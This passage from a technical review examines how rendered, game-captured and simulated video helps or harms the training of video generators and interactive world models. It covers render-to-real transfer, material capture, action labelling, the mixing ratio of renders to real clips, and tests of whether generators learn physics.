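These results are good evidence that a generator can learn re-filming from renders well enough to use it on real clips, but they don't show that renders are necessary. DaS came fairly close in camera rotation without any synchronised video, and it started from a different generator. The camera scores also come from structure from motion applied to the generated clips, so they have some of the errors described earlier. Nobody filmed the WebVid scenes from a second position, so the generated views can't be checked against real ones. ReCamMaster has trouble with hands and very small objects.

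### The same scene with one thing changed

A renderer can repeat a scene and change only one thing, such as the weather or the colour of a car. People can't do this with a film camera outside very controlled settings, because an actor never moves in exactly the same way twice and the daylight keeps changing. These pairs of clips are useful because every difference between them comes from that one change.

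*Matrix-Game 4.0* varies the level of detail. Zhang and colleagues recorded 1,712 hours of play in four Unreal Engine scenes and rendered every frame twice from the same camera position. One version has full detail. In the other, buildings are plain boxes, each tree is a cylinder with a sphere, the ground is a grey checkerboard and the sky is black. They then fine-tuned the video model Wan2.2 to turn the plain version into the detailed one. During play, an ordinary game engine renders the plain version and the video model adds the detail, at up to 83 frames a second on one consumer graphics card.

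The engine also supplies exact captions. It records which objects are visible in each frame and what they are doing, and a template turns the record into text, so no vision model has to infer what the video shows.

Zhang and colleagues measured speed carefully but judged picture quality only from examples. They trained a separate model for each game and tested it on clips of the same places as the training clips. The experiment therefore doesn't show that these models would work in a new place, let alone on real footage.

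AI models can make approximate pairs from a single video. Cohen-Bar and colleagues did this for *RealMaster*, but discarded about 60 per cent of the clips after checking whether the faces still matched. Approximate pairs may be good enough for changes that don't involve a recognisable face.

### Materials and light

The brightness of a matte surface is roughly the share of light it reflects multiplied by the light that falls on it. A white wall that reflects 80 per cent of a dim light of strength 0.25 has a brightness of 0.2, and so does a dark wall that reflects 20 per cent of a light of strength 1. Software can't tell the two cases apart from the pixels alone, so it has to guess from the context. To learn to guess, it needs examples with known materials.

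Games compute these materials for every frame and then discard them. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative World Renderer*, recorded them from two commercial games, *Cyberpunk 2077* and *Black Myth: Wukong*. Their software intercepts the game's instructions to the graphics card. A single frame involves thousands of images, in formats that differ from game to game, so they first inspected sample frames by hand to find which images held the G-buffers. The software then displays those images next to the finished picture, across two joined monitors, and records the whole screen as video. This gave 4 million frames, or about 37 hours at 30 frames a second.

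Each frame comes with the same five G-buffers that *NeuralSRender* uses. The recordings show the lights' effect on the picture but include no data on the lights themselves, such as their exact positions. The game stores surface directions relative to the world. Huang and colleagues couldn't reliably find the camera's orientation to convert them, so they calculated new ones from the depth.

Huang and colleagues used data captured from *Cyberpunk 2077* to fine-tune *DiffusionRenderer* (2025), a video model that estimates G-buffers from footage, and tested it on 39 clips from *Black Myth: Wukong*. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error for metal fell from 0.134 to 0.024. The error for roughness fell only from 0.237 to 0.218, and the error for surface direction from 45.0 to 42.6 degrees, which is still very large. Some of the improvement may come from learning the conventions of the capture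 method, which was the same for both games. But the fine-tuned model also did better on Sintel, which they didn't capture themselves.

The evidence is weaker on real footage because nobody knows the true materials. Huang and colleagues collected 40 videos from the web and had the AI model Gemini 3 Pro rank the estimates from the original model and two fine-tuned versions. The original had an average rank of 2.35 (1 is best) for how plausible the metal looked, and the version trained with added motion blur had 1.75. They also asked 25 graphics experts to compare the original with a fine-tuned version on a few of these clips. The experts agreed with Gemini 61 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

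Developers can also estimate the G-buffers of real clips and then train a generator on those clips. *RGBX-Next* does this and produces very realistic pictures, because the generator learns how things look from real footage. *NeuralSRender* does much the same in its second stage. But the estimator still has to learn what materials look like, and exact examples come almost entirely from renders. Here, too, rendered data may be more useful for training the estimator than for training the generator.

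Huang and colleagues release the game recordings for non-commercial research only, in line with the policies of the two games' developers. A company that wants to sell its generator would need permission to use them or scenes of its own.

### Which actions caused each frame

An interactive world model generates the next frames of a video from the frames so far and the player's latest key press or mouse movement. To learn this, it needs video with a record of what the player did at each moment. Recordings of people playing games rarely include such a record, and filmed video has no key presses to record.

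Developers can record gameplay themselves. *The Matrix* (2024) used a cheating tool to read the character's position from a running game's memory and matched it with the recorded frames. Skywork AI's *Matrix-Game* (2025) used more than 1,000 hours of Minecraft with keyboard and mouse labels and over 2,700 hours without them. The labels must be timed exactly to the frames, or the model learns that a key press takes effect too early or too late. *Matrix-game 2.0* (2025) names poor timing as a common fault of existing datasets, and its developers built an Unreal Engine pipeline to avoid it.

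Recordings of human players are also biased, because people spend most of their time moving forward. In one Minecraft dataset, VPT, the forward key accounts for 50 per cent of key inputs and the backward key for 0.3 per cent. In *GameFactory*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead used scripts to play Minecraft for 70 hours, pressing each of the four movement keys equally often. They then trained the same model on each dataset. After training on human play, the model showed the player standing still when the command was to walk backwards, and moving forward when the command was to jump on the spot. After training on scripted play, it showed both actions correctly. Its movement error, measured by optical flow, was also less than half as large, although the test clips seem to come from the scripted dataset, which would favour the model trained on it.

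The obvious danger is that everything the model generates will look like Minecraft. Yu and colleagues dealt with this by learning the look and the controls separately:

1. They fine-tuned a pretrained video generator on Minecraft using LoRA modules, which learned the game's blocky style.
2. They froze the generator and the LoRA modules, and trained a new module to respond to keys and mouse movements. The style was already accounted for, so this module could improve the predictions mainly by learning the controls.
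3. They removed the LoRA modules and kept the control module.

The resulting model responds to the same keys in a cherry orchard or a furnished room. In such scenes, its optical-flow error was 54, compared with 43 in Minecraft and 76 for a model that learned the look and controls together. Seventy hours of a very unrealistic game were enough to teach basic movement because the pretrained generator had already learned what the world looks like.

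More recent systems combine several sources of video. *Matrix-Game 3.0* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Unreal Engine scenes, automatic recordings of commercial games and four collections of real video. *Matrix-Game 3.5* (2026) was trained on a similar mixture. On a benchmark of one-minute videos, it followed camera instructions more accurately than the methods it was compared with.

### Inferring the actions instead

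*Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind model that learned controls without any action labels, from 30,000 hours of internet video of 2D platform games. One network, the encoder, takes the frames so far and the next frame, and picks one of eight codes to represent the change. Another network, the decoder, predicts the next frame from only the earlier frames and the code. A choice among eight codes carries just 3 bits, while a colour frame of 160 by 90 pixels contains 43,200 numbers, so the code can't describe the whole picture. Training therefore pushes the encoder to use the code for whatever the earlier frames don't reveal, which in a platform game is mostly what the player did.

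After training, the player chooses the code directly. Nobody tells the player what the codes mean, but each one has a consistent effect, so the player can learn them like the buttons on a new controller. Bruce and colleagues also tested the codes on CoinRun, a game that Genie had almost certainly never seen. They labelled videos of expert play with the codes and trained a program to predict which code the expert would choose. With as few as 200 examples to connect codes to real buttons, the program did as well as one trained on the true actions.

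This is strong evidence that large labelled datasets aren't needed, at least for simple controls. A small labelled set can also train a network that labels much more video, as in VPT. But a key press that changes nothing on the screen can't be inferred from video, and eight codes are too few for a keyboard combined with a mouse that can move at any speed. The original Genie also ran at about one frame a second and had a memory of only 16 frames. Genie 3 runs in real time, but Wang and colleagues point out that its training methods aren't public, so we can't tell from it how much labelled play such a system needs.

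Filmed video has no record of key presses, but a pose estimator can infer some of them from the camera's movement. If the camera moves forward, the action is "forward". Opening a door or firing a weapon is much harder to infer, though most current systems don't offer such actions. *From Pixels to States* (2026), a survey of game world models, finds that interaction is still largely limited to looking around and moving. The comparison in *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) lists only movement and rotation for *The Matrix* and the first three Matrix-Game models. Engine labels are therefore most valuable for actions that few models have learned. *Matrix-Game 4.0* avoids the problem by leaving the game's rules to the engine, which decides whether a shot hits, while the video model only draws the result.

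### Rare and dangerous events

Footage of dangerous events such as car crashes is scarce, but a simulator can stage them repeatedly from any angle without hurting anyone. In robotics, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in *Robotic Video World Models* that collecting real interactions can be too expensive or unsafe. Filtering training data makes the shortage worse for video generators. For example, NVIDIA and Alibaba both removed shaky clips, and many recordings of real accidents are probably shaky.

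Exact labels for these rendered events describe what happened in the simulation, not what would happen in reality, which weakens the case for rendering them. Mei and colleagues explain that simulators simplify physics to save computation and are especially inaccurate for objects that bend or deform. A crash consists largely of such deformation. Rendered crashes could therefore teach a generator the cars' positions and speeds but also the wrong way for metal to crumple.

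## Does rendered video improve a video generator, and does the generator copy its look?

A video generator trained on renders learns to copy their look as well as their perspective and motion. Adding renders is therefore worthwhile only if they improve the output's movement and geometry more than they harm its appearance. Researchers have measured the improvement much more carefully than the harm.

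### Adding 51,000 renders to a large generator

Zhao and colleagues at ByteDance ran the most direct test. They took a generator with 8 billion weights, already trained on more than 200 million real videos, and trained it further on a mix of real clips and 51,211 rendered ones. In 32,847 of the renders, made in Blender, a moving camera films a still object. In the other 18,364, made in Unreal Engine, a person moves around a simple room. Each render has a single subject.

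Zhao and colleagues chose three tasks that generators of the time did badly. The first was showing people dancing or doing gymnastics, because their limbs often merge, vanish or multiply in generated video. The second was an orbiting shot, in which the camera circles a subject that has to keep its shape from every side. The third was putting a subject on a plain background, so that an editor can cut it out and place it in another scene. They wrote ten prompts for each task and generated two five-second clips per prompt. Human raters then judged whether each clip succeeded.

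| Task | Original model | After training with renders | Best of three commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gymnastics | 9% | 61% | 15% |
| Dance | 30% | 86% | 44% |
| Orbiting shot | 20% | 80% | 26% |
| Plain background | 26% | 84% | 4% |

Each task had only 20 clips, so chance could easily shift a success rate by 20 points, but the smallest gain over the original model was 52 points. The orbiting shots showed subjects such as a panda, a birthday cake and a cargo ship, which Zhao and colleagues say were entirely unlike anything in the renders. The generator had therefore learned a camera movement from renders and applied it to subjects that appeared only in its real training video.

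The automatic measurements are less convincing. Confidence scores from a network that locates body joints were only slightly higher for the new model's gymnasts than for the original's (0.791 against 0.779, on a scale from 0 to 1). For the orbiting shots, Zhao and colleagues reconstructed the scene with structure from motion and measured how far the reconstructed points were from their positions in the frames. The average error over all points was 1.077 for the new model, only slightly below the original's 1.159, and the commercial model Kling 1.6 did better, with 0.972.

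The human ratings are better evidence than the measure Zhao and colleagues prefer, the average over each model's 1,000 best points, which fell from 0.437 to 0.135. That measure favours the model with more points. The new model's best 1,000 were the top 2 per cent of its 42,895 points, while the original's were the top 6 per cent of its 16,548.

### Which renders helped

The gains depended heavily on how Zhao and colleagues made and described the renders. They changed one thing at a time and measured success after each change.

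| What they changed | Test | Worse version | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: random, or front and following shots | Body stays intact | 13% | 77% |
| Rendering: low-cost or full quality | Gymnastics | 41.7% | 83.3% |
| Rendering: low-cost or full quality | Plain background | 17.5% | 95% |
| 3D models: low or high quality | Orbiting shot | 22.5% | 85% |
| 3D models: low or high quality | Plain background | 92.5% | 95% |
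| Captions: generic or detailed | "Uprock" dance move | 2% | 98% |
| Captions: generic or detailed | "Spin" dance move | 16% | 84% |
| Captions: generic or detailed | "Freeze" dance move | 0% | 66% |
| Captions: without or with a "rendered" tag | Dance | 12.5% | 90% |

(These rates aren't comparable with the main results. For gymnastics, the standard renders scored 83.3 per cent here but 61 per cent there.)

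Random camera positions are common in domain randomisation for detectors, which have to recognise a car from any angle. They did badly here for a generator, which also learns which angles are usual. With front views alone, 42 per cent of the generated people had collapsed bodies, and adding shots that follow the person reduced this to 23 per cent. Variety therefore helped when the shots stayed close to those camera operators use.

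Rendering quality also mattered more than it does for optical flow. Low-quality 3D models barely affected the success rate on plain backgrounds, but the objects in those clips often looked like cartoons. A generator can therefore score well on that test and still produce video that looks rendered.

The tag is meant to make the generator associate the rendered look with a word that ordinary prompts leave out. This usually seems to work, since success rose from 12.5 to 90 per cent. Zhao and colleagues also put the tags in the negative prompt, a list of things the generator should avoid, but this raised success only to 92.5 per cent.

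### How much to train on them

Zhao and colleagues also varied the share of renders in the mix and the number of training steps. In this test, they counted a clip as a success only if it followed the prompt and showed no visual pattern from the renders.

| Share of renders | 3,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 15,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 55% | 75% | 85% | 80% |

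The total number of renders the model trains on seems to matter more than their share of the training clips. If every step uses the same number of clips, 15,000 steps with 10 per cent renders include as many renders as 3,000 steps with 50 per cent, and the success rates are similar, at 60 and 55 per cent. By that count, the best result came after about 5,000 steps' worth of renders. Training for longer gave no improvement, and the failures increasingly showed the renders' colours. The drop from 85 to 80 per cent is too small by itself to show a decline.

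*InSpatio-WorldFM* (2026), which describes a generator that lets users move through a scene, takes the same precaution. The generator was fine-tuned on Unreal Engine renders for only a limited number of steps, because too many would make its output less realistic. The paper reports that even this limited fine-tuning made changes of viewpoint much more stable.

### Subtracting the rendered look

Even with a good mix and tagged captions, some of the rendered look remained. To remove more of it, Zhao and colleagues developed SimDrop, which trains a second generator, the reference model, to imitate the look of the renders. Its captions deliberately leave out whatever the renders should teach, such as the person's movements. During generation, SimDrop then subtracts the reference model's contribution at every denoising step:

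lₖ = V_θ(lₖ₋₁, t) − α·[V_σ(lₖ₋₁, t̂) − V_σ(lₖ₋₁, n̂)] + β·[V_θ(lₖ₋₁, t) − V_θ(lₖ₋₁, n)].

Here lₖ is the latent after step k, V_θ is the generator trained on the mix, and V_σ is the reference model. The generator's prompt and negative prompt are t and n, and the reference model's are t̂ and n̂. The last term is ordinary classifier-free guidance. The middle term moves the latent opposite to the change that the reference model's prompt makes in its prediction, which should mostly be towards the rendered look.

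For one number in the latent, the generator might predict 0.50 with its prompt and 0.48 with its negative prompt, while the reference model predicts 0.70 and 0.40. Zhao and colleagues always set β to 7.5, so guidance adds 7.5 × 0.02 = 0.15 to the generator's 0.50. With α = 0.2, SimDrop then subtracts 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06, which lowers the result from 0.65 to 0.59. The reference model's captions leave out the movement because the subtraction would also weaken the dancing if the model had learned it along with the look. A reference model as large as the generator would roughly double the computation for each clip.

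Evaluators compared clips made with and without SimDrop. At α = 0.2, they preferred the SimDrop clip in 39.5 per cent of pairs and the other clip in 7.9 per cent, and saw no difference in the rest. At α = 0.1, the shares were 26.3 and 2.6 per cent. These percentages match whole numbers of pairs out of 38, so the 7.9 per cent may be three pairs. SimDrop probably helps, but both clips in each pair came from a generator trained on renders. Zhao and colleagues say that their model keeps the original's realism, but they report no ratings comparing its appearance with the original's.

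### Would real footage have worked as well?

The main ratings don't fill that gap. Raters had instructions to ignore the beauty and naturalness of people's movements, along with hands, feet and faces, where generated people often look wrong. They were supposed to fail clips in which the person or object looked animated, so the ratings penalise an obvious cartoon look but not a slightly artificial skin tone.

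The prompts are also narrower than the task names suggest. All ten gymnastics prompts describe a backflip or something close to it. All ten prompts for orbiting shots end with the words "spin shot", and "spin" is also one of the camera movements in the rendering script. The new model probably learned what the phrase meant from its training captions. The other models lacked that training, so some of their failures may come from misinterpreting the prompt.

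The commercial models were Kling 1.6, Runway Gen-3 Alpha and the first Sora, which are all now out of date. Comparisons such as those in *DemoFoundry* (2026) use newer generators like MiniMax-H3 and LTX-2.5. The comparison with the original model is more useful, because it at least starts from the same network.

That comparison still lacks an important control: a version of the model trained on extra real footage of dancers, gymnasts and orbiting cameras. The extra training steps alone can't explain the gains, since the same kind of training failed with random cameras or generic captions. But detailed captions raised success on the uprock from 2 to 98 per cent, so real dance clips with equally detailed captions might have produced much of the same improvement. Renders seem harder to replace for orbiting shots, because people rarely film a full circle around a subject.

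*Lighting-grounded Video Generation with Renderer-based Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a generator that lets users control the lighting, and compares it with a version trained without the renders, on the real clips alone. That version produced mostly even, incorrect light. The paper attributes this to the limited range of lighting in ordinary footage, though a larger real set with more varied lighting might have helped too.

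### Using the motion and discarding the frames

In *Learning to Generate Highly Dynamic Videos using Synthetic Motion Data*, Jin, Won and colleagues (2026) avoid the rendered look by training their system, DynaVid, on the renders' optical flow rather than the rendered frames. Optical flow contains no colour information. One network generates the flow for a new video, and a second, trained only on real video, generates frames that follow it.

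The rendered video consists of two sets made in Blender. In one, animated characters perform vigorous movements such as breakdancing in front of a fixed camera. In the other, the camera moves quickly through cities and landscapes on smooth paths between positions chosen in advance. Blender computes the optical flow from the movement of each visible surface point.

Both networks start from Wan2.2, whose compression network expects colour video, so Jin and colleagues convert the flow into colours. They first shrink each flow vector f to a length of

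s = min(1, √(|f|/s_f)),

where |f| is the distance in pixels and s_f is a distance that only 1 per cent of movements exceed. The direction of movement sets the hue and s sets the brightness, so a still point is black. If s_f is 40 pixels, a point that moves 10 pixels has a brightness of √(10/40) = 0.5, and one that moves 2.5 pixels has 0.25. Without the square root the second value would be about 0.06, and small movements would be almost invisible.

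Jin and colleagues first train the motion network on flow estimated from real videos, to teach it how things ordinarily move. They then fine-tune it on a mix of real and rendered flow. To control the camera, they also give the network the camera's path.

The frame network learns from real videos paired with their estimated flow. Some of these estimates are very wrong, so Jin and colleagues check them by following each pixel to the next frame and back. In the worst case, a pixel ended up 1,080 pixels from where it started. They discard the worst tenth of the clips, those with an error above 1.19 pixels. Without this filter, the finished videos followed the requested motion less closely, and heads sometimes appeared in the wrong place.

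### What happens when the test clips are renders too

The DynaVid paper tests its system on 100 real clips of ordinary scenes from the stock-footage site Pexels and on 100 new renders of people made with the paper's own script. The table gives the FVD for several versions of the system and for unmodified Wan2.2.

| Version | Real clips | Rendered clips |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | 1,172 | 1,776 |
| DynaVid | 1,126 | 1,352 |
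| No rendered motion | 1,077 | 1,879 |
| No real flow in fine-tuning | 1,886 | 1,230 |
| No filtering of real clips | 1,093 | 1,384 |
| Trained on rendered frames | 1,231 | 698 |

The last version was trained on the rendered videos themselves, mixed with real ones. Its FVD was 104 points worse than DynaVid's on real clips but 654 points better on rendered clips. Jin and colleagues inspected its output and found that it looked artificial. It scored well on the rendered clips because it looked like them. A developer who tested only on rendered clips would have chosen this version and mistaken its artificial look for an improvement.

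Automatic quality scores wouldn't have revealed the problem either. On the real test set, the version trained on rendered frames scored slightly higher than DynaVid for aesthetics (0.597 against 0.581) and image quality (0.747 against 0.734). Detecting the problem requires looking at the clips or comparing them with real footage. FVD values from 100 clips are unreliable, so the 104-point difference on real clips would be weak evidence without the visible change in appearance.

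The same problem affects DynaVid's best result. Rendered motion improved FVD by 527 points on the rendered clips. This gain can't come from copying a rendered look, because the frame network was never trained on renders. But the test clips came from the same script as the training motion, so the motion network may have learned the script's typical movements instead of vigorous movement in general. On real clips, the system did slightly better without rendered motion, although ordinary stock footage has few of the movements the renders were meant to provide. Real breakdancing clips would be a better test. *PISA Experiments* (2025), which fine-tuned a generator on simulated falling objects, also found larger gains on simulated tests than on real ones.

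Leaving the real flow out of fine-tuning worsened FVD on real clips by 759 points, far more than training on rendered frames did. Flow contains no surface color or shadows, so the damage must have come from the motion. A generator can therefore copy the motion in renders as well as their look, and removing the rendered frames prevents only the copying of their look.

Jin and colleagues compared DynaVid's camera control with that of AC3D and GEN3C. On ordinary real camera paths, DynaVid's average rotation error was 0.114, between GEN3C's 0.081 and AC3D's 0.135. On rapid rendered paths, its error was 0.929, about a fifth lower than the others' but eight times its own error on ordinary paths, so it follows fast cameras only roughly. The system produced a convincing dancing panda, but it has trouble with several people moving at once, since most of the renders show only one person.

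The comparison with rendered frames doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues' results. Jin and colleagues mention neither caption tags nor a reference model for the rendered-frame version, and Zhao and colleagues' generator also produced animated-looking people without tags. Nobody has compared DynaVid with a generator trained on tagged renders using the same base model and prompts.

### Separating motion from appearance inside the network

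Developers can also train on rendered frames but limit which parts of the network learn from them. *HumanVid* (2024) animates a photograph of a person using a series of poses and a camera path. The first stage of training adjusts most of the network, including the parts responsible for appearance, and the second adjusts only the camera encoder and the layers that connect frames over time. The table gives results on real TikTok dance videos. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is like FVD but compares single frames, so it reflects appearance more directly.

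| Where the renders are used | FVD | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere, real clips only | 1,067 | 53.1 |
| In both stages | 980 | 56.3 |
| Only in the second stage | 692 | 41.4 |

Using renders in both stages improved the videos but made their individual frames less like real ones. When the renders affected only motion and camera control, the scores for both videos and frames improved. The test clips are real, so this is better evidence than a gain on renders. However, the clips all have a still camera, so they don't test camera control. The training settings also had a large effect. On another test, using four times as many clips per training step improved FVD from 960 to 733.

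The look of rendered video is rarely separated completely from its motion. *3DTrajMaster* (2024), which lets users set the paths of people and animals in 3D, uses a removable module to absorb the look of its Unreal Engine renders, much as Yu and colleagues did with Minecraft. Removing the module entirely made the subjects follow their paths less accurately, because it had also learned some of the motion. *3DTrajMaster* therefore keeps the module at reduced strength, which makes the paths more accurate than removing it would, but the picture quality slightly worse.

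Another way to limit the rendered look is to train on renders first and real video afterwards, as Lu and colleagues did with their render-to-photo translator.

### Do more renders keep helping?

Fei, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Role of Synthetic Data Augmentation in Controllable Human-Centric Video Generation*, varied the ratio of rendered to real clips much more widely. Their generator takes a photograph of a person and a sequence of body shapes and facial expressions, and produces a video of that person following the sequence.

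They first trained it on a large set of real videos from the Chinese site Bilibili, then fine-tuned it on renders for 30,000 steps. On real clips of people speaking, FVD fell from 8.71 to 7.15, and a score for how well the generated face matched the photograph rose from 0.432 to 0.467. (Their FVD values are on a different scale from those above.) But they didn't fine-tune another copy on real clips for the same 30,000 steps, so some of the gain may come from the additional training.

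The main experiment used a small set of real clips of people speaking, plus up to eight times as many renders. Each model trained for the same number of steps and was tested on real videos from another collection. In the table, PSNR and SSIM measure how closely generated frames match the real ones, and higher is better. LPIPS measures visual difference with a neural network, and lower is better.

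| Rendered : real | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FVD | Face match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:1 | 18.13 | 0.694 | 0.226 | 12.93 | 0.504 |
| 1:1 | 18.85 | 0.712 | 0.209 | 10.61 | 0.591 |
| 2:1 | 19.05 | 0.732 | 0.203 | 8.85 | 0.621 |
| 4:1 | 19.32 | 0.711 | 0.192 | 8.56 | 0.630 |
| 8:1 | 18.69 | 0.721 | 0.203 | 10.48 | 0.650 |

Every mixture of real and rendered clips beat real clips alone on all five measures, but the gains didn't grow steadily. Three measures were best at 4:1, SSIM was best at 2:1, and the face match was still improving at 8:1. Most of the improvement in FVD came from the first two additions.

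Fei and colleagues attribute the decline at 8:1 to excessive or poor renders and the remaining difference between renders and reality. The fixed number of training steps is another possible reason. If clips were sampled evenly, half of the training examples were real at 1:1 but only a ninth at 8:1, so the 8:1 model trained on less real video as well as more renders. Longer training might have raised the best ratio. Each ratio also seems to have had only one training run, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

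The large benefit from renders probably depends on the shortage of real clips. A model trained repeatedly on a small set of clips can memorise the few people in them, and almost any new faces and movements would make this harder. The networks also started from weights pretrained on other images and video, although Fei and colleagues describe them as trained from scratch. The experiment therefore shows that renders can supplement a small, specialised collection, but a ratio of 4:1 isn't a sensible target for a developer with 100 million real clips.

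### Choosing renders that resemble the test videos

Fei and colleagues suspected that some renders were more useful than others, so they tried choosing them at random, by hand and with CLIP. They trained each model on 210 real clips and 50 renders. For the CLIP version, they turned the renders and the test videos into feature vectors and kept the renders whose vectors were closest in direction to those of the test videos.

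| Selection | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Face match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.49 | 0.817 | 0.128 | 0.302 |
| By hand | 24.33 | 0.818 | 0.127 | 0.302 |
| CLIP similarity | 24.52 | 0.825 | 0.122 | 0.345 |

Selecting renders with CLIP gave the best results on every measure, but the selection was based on similarity to the test videos. This weakens the result as evidence of general improvement. The model never trained on the test videos, so it couldn't memorise them, but the advantage of CLIP selection might disappear on other videos, even of the same kind of subject. A fairer test would choose renders by their similarity to one group of real videos and measure the results on another.

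The method could still suit someone who knows in advance which video they want to make. For example, a studio animating a particular costume could render similar costumes and fine-tune on those. Even for that use, the experiment lacks a model trained on the 210 real clips alone, so it shows which renders were better but not whether adding 50 renders helped at all. None of the four scores measures motion directly, so the claim that CLIP selection gives smoother movement depends on example clips. The ratio experiment isn't affected by these problems, because Fei and colleagues didn't use the test videos to choose its renders.

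Developers of large generators use a much smaller share of renders. *Seaweed-7B* (2025), a report on a ByteDance generator, describes a collection of roughly 100 million clips, with a few million renders mixed in to improve camera movement and keep bodies intact. Interactive world models use a larger share of renders and game recordings, but *EchoWM* (2026) still adds general internet video to give the model a wider range of appearances than games provide.

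## Do generators learn physics from simulated video?

Training on rendered clips can improve how people and objects move in a generator's videos, but most of the evidence comes from raters who judged whether the movement looked right. Movement can look right to a viewer even when it is physically wrong. For example, a ball dropped from 1 metre lands after √(2 × 1/9.8) ≈ 0.45 seconds. If a generated video shows it landing after 0.6 seconds, few viewers will notice, although the ball is falling as if gravity were little more than half its real strength.

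People who say a generator has learned physics may mean that its output looks more plausible, that it correctly predicts what happens in situations like those in its training set, or that it also predicts correctly outside that range, for instance at higher speeds. Only the last of these suggests that the model has learned a general rule.

Plausibility is the easiest to score because nobody needs to know the true outcome. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a clip one point for each of five laws it doesn't visibly break, such as the rule that solid objects don't pass through each other, so the slow ball would probably get full marks. Zhao and colleagues' gains in keeping bodies and camera views consistent are also gains in plausibility. Text prompts add another problem, which *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out: a generated apple may fall only because the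 prompt describes it falling.

Simulation gives the clearest test of a generator's predictions because the simulator computes the true outcome from the starting state. Researchers can also choose which object speeds and sizes appear in training, so they know which test cases are new, which they can't be sure of with a generator trained on internet video.

### Balls in a flat world

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, ran the most tightly controlled test. They used the physics program Box2D to simulate coloured balls, drawn as flat shapes. The videos showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball flying sideways while gravity pulled it down. A diffusion model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generated the other 29. The compression network was pretrained,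 but the denoising network started from random weights, so everything it learned about motion came from the simulator.

The training balls had radii of 0.7 to 1.5 units and speeds of 1 to 4 units per second. The tests outside these ranges used radii as small as 0.3 and as large as 2, and speeds as low as 0 and as high as 6. Kang and colleagues measured the average difference between the true speed and the speed in the generated video. Reading speeds from pixels causes an error of about 0.010 even in the true videos, so that is the best possible score.

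For constant-speed motion within the training range, a small network trained on 30,000 videos had an error of 0.022. A network with 310 million weights, trained on 3 million videos, reached 0.012, which is almost perfect. Outside the range, the larger network's error was 0.427, about 36 times as high. In all three set-ups, more data and larger networks reduced the errors within the range but didn't fix the high errors outside it.

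The failure is striking because the rule is so simple. A ball with a speed of 5 moves half a unit per frame, and the input frames show two of these moves. The model only had to keep moving the ball by the same amount. Supplying the starting values as numbers didn't help, and supplying them as text made the errors outside the range considerably worse.

Kang and colleagues also left gaps inside the training range. A model trained only on very slow and very fast balls tended to change the speed of a medium-speed ball towards one of those extremes. With a narrower gap, it usually kept the correct speed. Adding back a few of the missing speeds also helped, even though the total number of videos stayed the same. In collisions, the model did well on pairs of speeds surrounded by training examples and badly on pairs beyond them.

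### New combinations of familiar objects

Kang and colleagues studied a more practical question, whether a generator can handle familiar objects in new combinations. They simulated scenes in which four objects, chosen from eight kinds, fall and collide. They trained on up to 60 of the 70 possible sets of four, kept ten for testing, and asked ten people whether each generated video obeyed the laws of physics.

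| Weights in the network | Sets in training | Judged abnormal, familiar sets | Judged abnormal, new sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 90 million | 60 | 3% | 24% |

The large improvement from 67 to 10 per cent is in plausibility, which raters judged by first impression, without comparing the videos with the true outcomes. PSNR, which measures how closely a video matches the true outcome, rose only from 25.5 to 27.3 on new sets, while the model trained on 60 sets scored 32.4 on familiar ones. Some plausible videos had the wrong ending, for example when a difference of about a pixel decided whether a ball would fit through a gap.

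The ten held-out sets were also only partly new to the model trained on the other 60. Any two kinds of object appear together in 15 of the 70 sets, so leaving out ten can't remove a pair completely, and the model had seen every pair in the same scene.

As the number of sets grew, the number of videos also rose from 600,000 to 6 million, so we can't tell from this experiment whether variety or volume was responsible. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues separated the two for still images in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026). They trained diffusion models from scratch on pictures of simple shapes drawn by a program, varying how many combinations of properties appeared and how many pictures showed each one. Many combinations with few pictures each worked better than the reverse. This supports Kang and colleagues' advice to add new combinations instead of more examples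 of the old ones.

### How the models choose what to copy

Kang and colleagues concluded that, outside the training range, their models imitate a similar training example instead of applying a rule. In one test, the training balls all moved quickly to the right. Given a slow ball, the model made it speed up. When mirrored videos were added to the training set, so that it also contained fast balls moving left, a slow ball moving right would occasionally turn around. No law of motion would produce that, but a model that picks out a training video and continues it might. (The model can't simply be choosing the nearest velocity, because a fast ball moving right is still a closer match than one moving left.)

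To find out which properties determine the match, the researchers trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then showed it a blue ball. The model kept the colour and turned the ball into a square. It likewise turned a red square into a ball, and there were no exceptions in 1,400 tests. Similar tests with other pairs of properties showed that colour was the most likely to stay the same, followed by size, speed and then shape. The order was the same with a different compression network.

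Their explanation is that the models preserve the attribute whose alteration would change the most pixels. A circle covers π/4, or 79 per cent, of a square of the same width, so turning one into the other affects about a fifth of the square's area, while recolouring the square affects all of it. They checked this with blue balls and red rings, where turning a ring into a ball means filling the hole, which changes many more pixels. The models no longer always preserved colour, and a red ring sometimes became a red ball and sometimes a blue ring.

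The preferences were strongest when properties conflicted at the extremes of the training range. Over most of the range, the model could correctly handle new pairings of size and speed. It also correctly showed a square and a ball moving at once after training on clips in which only one or the other moved. In another test, however, a red ball that had never appeared in the bouncing clips sometimes vanished after a collision.

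### Dropping real objects

*PISA Experiments* used scenes closer to what people want to generate than flat balls. It fine-tuned Open-Sora, a generator pretrained on real video, on two-second clips of falling household objects rendered with Kubric. For the real tests, the team hung objects from an invisible wire in places such as offices, kitchens and parks, released them, and filmed 361 drops with phones on tripods. The generator received the first frame and had to produce a video of the fall.

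The main measure is the average distance between the centres of the real and generated objects. The table also includes CogVideoX, the most accurate of the other seven generators on the real drops.

| Model | Real drops | Simulated drops of new objects |
|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX | 0.138 | 0.101 |
| Open-Sora, original | 0.175 | 0.130 |
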